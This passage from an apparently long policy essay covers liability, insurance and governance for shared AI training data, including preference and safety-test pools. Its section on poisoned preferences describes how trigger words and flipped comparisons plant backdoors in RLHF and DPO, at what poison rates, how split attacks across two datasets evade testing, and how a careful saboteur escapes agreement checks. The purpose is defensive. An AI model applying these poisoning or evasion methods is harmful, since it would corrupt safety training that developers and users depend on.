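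B can then claim the others' shares, €300,000 from A and €50,000 each from C, D and E. If all four pay, B bears only the €50,000 that matches its share of the fault. But if A has no assets, B recovers only €150,000 and bears €350,000, seven times as much.

Article 82 doesn't say who bears a share that nobody can collect, so national law decides. Under section 426 of the German Civil Code, the remaining debtors divide it. If A's share of the fault is s, an institution with share w pays

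€500,000 × w / (1 − s) = €500,000 × 0.1 / 0.4 = €125,000

| If A cannot pay | B's final cost | Cost to each of C, D and E | Loss left with the patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| B bears A's share | €350,000 | €50,000 | €0 |
| The four divide A's share | €125,000 | €125,000 | €0 |
| Each institution owes only its own share | €50,000 | €50,000 | €300,000 |

The last row shows why the GDPR makes each institution liable for the full damage. When A, the most culpable institution, can't pay, someone else has to bear the loss. The patients had no part in choosing A as a partner, whereas B did and could have checked A's security and finances first. Dividing A's share among the four is fairer than leaving it with whichever institution the patients happened to sue.

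However, the rule gives well-funded hospitals a reason to avoid small or poor partners, even though those may be the institutions whose patients are missing from the data. An institution can avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible, so clear records of who made each decision protect careful members.

### Should the party best able to prevent the harm pay?

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. For many faults in a pool, that is the steward. Checking the licences of 60 datasets by hand takes about 40 hours, so 100 developers checking separately would spend 4,000 hours on work the steward could do once. If the steward's time costs €60 an hour, the check costs €2,400. Reducing the chance of a €500,000 claim by half a percentage point would justify that cost,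 because it would lower the expected loss by €2,500.

For some faults, it is better to hold someone other than the steward liable. A hospital can catch a misfiled scan more easily than the steward can, and only the developer can decide whether a robot may work near people.

The objection to holding data stewards liable is that they earn nothing from data they give away. A company can raise its prices to cover the risk of lawsuits, but LAION and university laboratories charge nothing, so their simplest response is to stop sharing. Liability also falls most heavily on those who are open about their data. Kneschke could sue LAION because it published a list that included his photograph, but photographers have no such list to check for a company's private dataset.

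There is little evidence that lawsuits end open sharing, though no one can count the datasets that institutions decided not to publish. LAION released Re-LAION-5B in August 2024 while Kneschke's case against it was pending. But he wanted an injunction, and a claim for millions in damages might have had a different effect.

The objection is convincing as a case against making stewards pay for every harm, but much less convincing as a case against requiring inexpensive checks. It would be reasonable for developers to pay for injuries caused by their products, since they profit from the data and can insure themselves. Stewards would pay only if they ignored a reported fault or skipped an inexpensive check, and contributors would pay only if they made false statements about their data or their permission to share it. Developers should also have to disclose which pools they used, because otherwise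 the law would reward them for hiding their sources.

### Insurance and safe harbours

Insurance could solve the problem of the partner with no assets. If A had carried €300,000 of cover, B would have ended up paying only its own share. A steward can require every member to have insurance, or buy one policy for the whole group so that the requirement doesn't shut out small institutions. If a pool of 34 laboratories has a 1% chance each year of a €500,000 claim, its expected loss is €5,000 a year. If the insurer adds 50% for its costs and profit, each laboratory pays about €220 a year.

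A real policy may cost much more, because nobody has good data on how often pools cause harm. One fault can also affect every model trained on the pool, so an insurer that covers many developers could face all their claims at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An institution therefore needs to check whether its existing policy covers a data pool. Insured institutions still need to be careful, because policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing and often exclude fines.

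A safe harbour protects a party from liability as long as it meets set conditions. Under section 512 of the US Copyright Act, a site that stores files for its users doesn't owe damages for their infringements if it doesn't know about them, removes the infringing material promptly after a notice and bans repeat offenders. The section also covers services that provide links. The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts on similar terms against claims over any kind of illegal content.

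These rules suit a hosting site such as Hugging Face better than a steward such as LAION, which selects the data. They protect a host from liability for what its users upload, but LAION chose and downloaded its pictures itself. They also don't excuse a host from its privacy duties. In *Russmedia* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that an online marketplace was a controller of the personal data in a user's advertisement, and that the hosting exemption did not release it from the GDPR.

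Legislators could write a safe harbour for stewards of open pools. To qualify, a steward would have to publish the source and licence of each sub-dataset, run the inexpensive checks, answer documented reports by a fixed date and notify registered users of corrections. It would lose the protection if it knew about a fault and kept distributing the data without a warning. The protection should cover claims for money but not court orders to correct or remove records. The developer's liability would stay the same, so an injured person could still claim against the developer. But a patient whose details leaked directly from the pool might have only the steward to claim against, so the safe harbour should exclude personal data or require the steward to carry insurance for such claims.

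## How should shared data that shapes AI behaviour be governed?

Developers use alignment-relevant data to shape or test how a model behaves. The right rules for sharing a record depend on what people could do with it. Stewards can publish ordinary example answers, but they should give large collections of attack prompts only to registered researchers and keep official safety tests secret. Provenance records, numbered releases and recall notices work for this data much as they do for scans and robot recordings. Checking the data is harder, because many records have no correct answer to check against.

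### What the data are and who supplies them

| Kind | What one record contains | How a developer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | A request and a good reply | To train the model to reply in a similar way |
| Refusals | A harmful request and a reply that declines it | To train the model to decline similar requests |
| Human preferences | A request, two or more replies and a person's choice between them | To train the model to give replies that people prefer |
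| Adversarial prompts | A request meant to make a model misbehave | To find weaknesses and write new refusals |
| Safety tests | Requests with rules for judging the replies | To measure how often a model misbehaves |

OpenAssistant is an open pool of example answers and preferences. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the release of 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers. LAION, the steward of LAION-5B, gave the project legal advice. Volunteers wrote both the user's requests and the assistant's replies. Others then labelled the messages for spam, rule violations and quality, and ranked competing replies. The team combined conflicting rankings by adapting Tideman's method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs and gives priority to the largest majorities.

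The volunteers also did most of the checking. If several of them flagged a message as spam, the software removed it. Moderators reviewed messages flagged for other reasons and used a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints and down-votes against them. A toxic-language detector gave deleted messages an average obscenity score of 1.97%, compared with 0.57% for messages that stayed. Both scores are low, so the detector could not have replaced the moderators, who may also have deleted messages for being inaccurate or badly written.

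Anyone may reuse the conversations, but a narrow group of people wrote them. In a survey of contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. Only 270 people, about 2% of the volunteers, answered the survey, and the team recruited them through the project's chat server, which favours the most active volunteers. A small number of very active volunteers wrote a significant share of the messages, so their opinions count for more in any model trained on the pool.

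MLCommons, the consortium behind the Croissant format, chose contributors much more strictly for a safety test called AILuminate. According to *AILuminate* (2025), the consortium considered more than 25 candidates, invited six to submit full proposals and hired three. Each wrote about a third of the prompts and had to state whether a language model had generated or translated any part of them. Fifteen volunteers then each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism.

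The first version of the MLCommons benchmark has 24,000 English prompts covering 12 hazards, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. Half are for developers to practise on. MLCommons publishes a tenth of these and provides the rest on request. The other half form the official test and are confidential. A group of AI models grades the replies. To train some of these models, MLCommons had three people judge each reply in a sample and took the majority view. The benchmark is still in development, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) cites version 1.4 of its standard.

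### Why these data are harder to check

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that the usual ways of checking annotators don't work for preferences, because annotators differ and no comparison has a true label. A further examination may show which of two doctors was right about a chest X-ray, but no examination can show whether a chatbot should answer a question about assisted dying frankly or cautiously. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports agreement rates of 76% for annotators whom OpenAI had screened for agreement and 63% for Anthropic's annotators.

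*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that Anthropic, in its early work, let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a few for very poor work. The paper distinguishes three views of what annotators are for: they may extend the developer's own judgement, supply evidence about what is right, or have the authority to decide how the model should behave. A steward who treats disagreement as error has adopted the view that annotators extend someone else's judgement, perhaps without noticing.

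The effects of training on alignment-relevant data can also be hard to predict from the records. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews experiments in which training on one narrow kind of data, such as incorrect advice, made models behave badly on unrelated subjects. Some of the data in those experiments was harmless in itself. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

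Publishing safety tests can make their scores unreliable, because a developer who trains on the test prompts gets a better score without making the model safer elsewhere. MIDRC withholds medical images for the same reason.

The effect on a grade can be large. AILuminate divides a model's rate of bad replies by that of a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns the grade "Good", and a ratio from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair". Suppose one supplier leaked its third of the official prompts, and a developer with a ratio of 1.8 trained its model to answer all of them safely. If the bad replies had been evenly spread across the suppliers, the ratio would fall to

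1.8 × 2/3 = 1.2

and the grade would rise from "Fair" to "Good". MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the test to look for this. A model that does much better on the old prompts than on the new ones has probably seen the old ones.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. MLCommons doesn't disclose which models grade the replies, because a developer could use them to filter its own system's output and get a perfect score. It acknowledges that the graders often mark safe replies as unsafe, that the standard follows US cultural norms, and that there was no public comment period. An independent auditor could inspect the confidential prompts and graders without publishing them. MLCommons could also publish prompts once it retires them, so everyone can see what earlier grades were based on.

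### Poisoned preferences

A common way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. If a person preferred reply A to reply B, training adjusts the scores to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the gap between the scores into the probability that a person prefers A. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score highly.

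Honest judgements limit how much a saboteur can distort an ordinary comparison. If 75 of 100 people prefer A to B, the best-fitting score gap between A and B is ln(75/25), or about 1.10. If a saboteur reverses ten of those 75 choices, the gap shrinks to ln(65/35), or about 0.62, but A still scores higher. Honest judgements don't limit a backdoor in this way, because honest records don't contain its trigger.

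Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested a backdoor on preference data that Anthropic had published. They added a trigger word to some requests and swapped the preferred and rejected replies. With 0.5% of the data (212 comparisons) poisoned, a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the safer reply 43% of the time when the trigger was present, down from 73%. Its accuracy did not fall when the trigger was absent.

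The finished language model was harder to corrupt. The backdoor survived the full training only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned. A weaker version appeared at 3% when Rando and Tramèr ran the last stage of training twice. They took this as a sign that the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned requests the model sees, whereas the number mattered more for simple backdoors in pretraining. But the second run repeated the same requests instead of adding new ones, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. The researchers also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that both stages used the same requests.

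Later work found attacks that need less poisoned data. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preferences was enough to plant a backdoor this way. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes PoisonBench, a wider set of tests in which small amounts of poisoned data also changed behaviour and models responded to variations of the trigger. Replacing human judges with a program that grades answers doesn't remove the risk. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports planting a backdoor in that kind of training with a small amount of bad data. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that an attacker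 who can only add comparisons may need a large number of them.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, the most important follow-up for stewards, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who reaches two datasets. They first trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 example answers, including 4,500 refusals. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 records, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Training on clean preferences then brought that rate close to zero, so the backdoor seemed to be gone.

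It came back when the preferences contained poison too. The table gives their results for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training on preferences | Poison in the preferences alone | Poison in both datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Needed 2% of the comparisons to work every time | Worked nearly every time with 0.5% of the refusals and at most 1% of the comparisons |
| With a reward model | Had no meaningful effect at 5% | Worked with 2% of the refusals and 5% of the comparisons |

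Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", because each part of the attack looks negligible when someone tests it alone. Suppose one steward maintains a pool of refusals and another a pool of preferences. Both could test their data carefully, find little wrong and still supply the two halves of a working backdoor. Only a developer who combines the pools can test for the backdoor, so developers need a way to report what they find to both stewards.

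Choosing data by test scores does not protect against poisoning. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of a set of preference pairs to favour replies with a negative attitude to AI. The models learned to prefer the attacker's reply in nearly all the poisoned pairs, yet their scores on the ordinary benchmark still improved. A developer choosing data by that score might therefore adopt the poisoned set. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training methods that tolerate a limited number of reversed labels. These methods are worth using, but the developer has to guess the limit.

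### An invented example: one institution disagrees

Suppose eight institutions each choose the better reply in the same 1,000 pairs. The steward calculates how often each institution's choice matches the majority of the other seven. Seven institutions match it about 75% of the time, and the eighth 61%. These figures are invented but realistic. If each institution independently picks the more popular reply with the same probability, 75% agreement with the majority means any two institutions agree about 65% of the time, close to the rate reported for Anthropic's annotators.

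The standard error, which measures how far a rate is likely to stray by chance, is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

The eighth institution is 14 points below the others, about ten standard errors, so chance is no explanation. But at least three different causes could produce exactly 61%:

| Cause | What would produce 61% | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Guessing on 56% of the comparisons | Repeat some comparisons without warning |
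| Sabotage | Reversing 28% of the choices on purpose | Look for a word, company or subject that the reversed choices share |
| Different values | Matching the majority on only 28% of 300 comparisons about one subject, and on 75% of the rest | Calculate agreement for each subject and ask for written reasons |

Repeating comparisons is the best test for carelessness. If the steward repeats 100 of them, guessing alone would change about 28 answers, while people with firm but unusual opinions would mostly choose the same reply again. The steward can also include comparisons with a clear right answer, such as two replies that differ only in an arithmetic mistake, because someone with different values would still pick the correct reply.

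Sabotage is harder to distinguish from different values, because a saboteur can be consistent and write plausible reasons. The steward could ask a separate group from the same region or profession to judge the disputed comparisons without seeing the first group's answers. If they make the same choices, sabotage is much less likely. The steward should also rule out a misunderstanding, such as one caused by badly translated instructions.

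A clever saboteur would not show up in these figures. It could judge the shared comparisons honestly and poison only the requests it writes itself, as the attacker does in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. Checking a random sample of those requests would hardly help. Suppose the saboteur contributes 1,000 comparisons of its own and reverses 5% of them, and an honest judge repeats a random 50. Two honest judges agree only 65% of the time, so the judge would disagree with about 17 or 18 of the 50 even if none were reversed. The reversals would add less than one disagreement on average. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 4,000 repeated judgements, four times the number of comparisons the saboteur contributed. This problem doesn't arise when an auditor can recognise the error on sight, as with a wrong diagnosis.

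The agreement rate is therefore better at finding honest dissenters than careful saboteurs, so it is dangerous to exclude institutions automatically when they fall below some threshold. If the eighth institution has different values, the right response depends on how the judgements will be used. A developer that wants annotators to apply its own rules can leave the institution out, but one that wants a model to reflect what the public thinks has to keep it. The steward serves both developers, so it should publish each institution's choices, identified by a code, instead of only the majority's. This takes almost no extra work, and developers can still calculate the majority.

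### What open projects and companies have tried

BigScience, an open research collaboration that built a multilingual language model, tried to plan for such disputes. Its plan, *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022), identifies seven groups with a stake in language data, including the people described in a text and those affected by the finished model. The plan was meant to let communities shape the rules for their own data and let people contest how others use that data. It also separates governance from the work of finding data and building tools, so that decisions about access are not left to the people who write the software.

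The plan promises people that they can remove their data. Deletion does little if researchers have already made and shared their own copies, so the plan calls for letting them use the data without copying them. Until the tools for this are ready, it relies on signed agreements. The same arrangement would suit a collection of dangerous prompts. It seems too restrictive for ordinary example answers, because outsiders who can't download the data are less likely to find mistakes in them.

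BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, made its training data openly downloadable and let programmers opt out. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes how it handled The Stack, 6.4 terabytes of openly licensed code from GitHub. Programmers can use a search tool to check whether The Stack includes their code and request its removal. At first, according to *The Stack* (2022), they had to fill in a form and then open a request in a private repository. BigCode later reduced the process to two clicks and automatically checked the GitHub username to confirm that the request came from the code's owner.

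By the time BigCode processed the data for its main model, 44 people had opted out. Programmers who did not opt out had not necessarily agreed, since many had probably never heard of The Stack. None of the people BigCode interviewed wanted to opt out, but it had found them through research institutes and open-data events. Some of those who opted out said BigCode should have asked first, or that using their code without payment was unfair.

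BigCode's terms require anyone with a copy of The Stack to update it to the latest usable version. The dataset had been downloaded 50,200 times by May 2023, but Hughes and colleagues describe no way of checking whether those users complied. They do acknowledge that an opt-out doesn't cover copies of a programmer's code that other people may have put in their own repositories.

An opt-out would be more complicated for conversations. When OpenAssistant deletes a message, it must also delete every reply that follows, so one volunteer's withdrawal can remove other people's work. A steward should explain this to volunteers before they contribute. Asking for consent at that point is also much easier than it is for web data, because volunteers know they are contributing.

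BigCode restricted access to some of its data. It paid crowd workers $39,000 to mark names, passwords and other private details in 12,000 samples of code, and used these annotations to train software that removes such details. Publishing the annotations would have given thieves a list of passwords, so only approved researchers can see them. The stewards keep the unfiltered 102 terabytes of source data, which they may need to trace where a piece of code came from.

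Contributors may also want to know whether their work made a difference. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) examined four urban planning projects that used AI and found that the projects described public participation mostly in prose, which was rarely kept with the data when it was used in later versions of a model. The paper proposes a "Participation Ledger" that records who contributed, on what terms, what changed as a result and which test shows the change. If residents object that a model ignores wheelchair users, for example, their objection becomes a test that developers run on every later version. The ledger would also let community representatives pause a feature if the organisation running the system had agreed to this. The ledger is still a specification, but a steward could adopt the record of terms and changes without the rest.

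AI companies have shared test results and tools more readily than training data. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI assessed each other's models for alignment problems, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Anthropic has also released Petri, a tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models, and added 70 scenarios to it in January 2026. This kind of exchange lets one company find faults in another's model without seeing its training data, but the company can't tell which contributor or pool caused them.

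A steward could fill that gap by running a confidential channel for reports. A developer who finds suspicious records would tell the steward, who would warn everyone registered as having the same release, without naming the developer. This anonymity would remove one reason for companies to hide that they trained on poisoned data, which they may hesitate to admit. The steward of a preference pool should also pass warnings to the stewards of pools that developers often combine with it, because of the two-stage attacks that Sanderson and colleagues found.

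### A light, a tiered or a strict regime?

The table compares three ways to run a pool of 100,000 comparisons. It uses an assumed cost of $3.25 for a person to judge a comparison again, which is what BigCode paid per sample of code. The real cost could be quite different, and staff and legal work would cost extra.

| | Light | Tiered | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may contribute | Anyone with an account | Anyone for ordinary records, identified contributors for refusals, preferences and tests | Vetted institutions under contract |
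| Who may use the data | Anyone | Anyone for ordinary records, registered researchers for attack prompts, only the steward and auditors for official tests | Approved users on the steward's platform |
| Comparisons judged again | None beyond volunteers' own ratings | 5,000, for about $16,000 | All 100,000, for $325,000 |
| Failures it should catch | Spam, abuse and mistakes that readers notice | Also careless contributors, and some leaked tests | Also most false identities and large-scale reversal of choices |
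| Failures it may miss | Fake accounts, planted records, one group's dominance | Careful sabotage, copies of the public records | Sabotage by an insider, opinions that all the institutions share |

OpenAssistant is good evidence for the light regime. Volunteers produced conversations in 35 languages, and people outside the large companies could study the kind of data those companies usually keep private. Anyone can check it for bias. For ordinary requests, such as how to write a cover letter, having many contributors brings a large benefit with little risk of harm. But the light regime depends on most contributors being honest and on faults being visible, and a backdoor made of 90 refusals is designed to be invisible.

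The case for the strict regime is that a steward can't take poison out of a model that someone has already trained, so spending more on prevention makes sense. Contracts also make false identities harder to use. But judging every comparison twice costs 20 times as much as the tiered regime's sample and still can't distinguish a few reversed choices from honest disagreement. Strict admission also narrows the range of contributors, and if they all share an opinion, their agreement will look like evidence of good data.

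I think the tiered regime is the best default, because it puts most of the restrictions where they prevent the most harm. Asking contributors of refusals and preferences to identify themselves is a modest burden, and the steward can keep their names private. The steward should limit how much of a small, influential set any one contributor supplies, and repeat some of each contributor's judgements. It should also require developers to test the finished model, since none of the three regimes would reliably catch a careful saboteur before training.

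The main weakness of tiers is that a steward has to decide where each record belongs, and one who fears criticism may restrict too much. Written rules would help. A record should be public unless the steward can name the harm that publication would do, and a researcher who is refused access should be able to appeal to someone outside the project. Restrictions should also end when the reason for them does. A safety test that MLCommons has retired no longer needs protection from developers who might train on it, so its prompts could move to the public tier, except any that would help someone carry out an attack.
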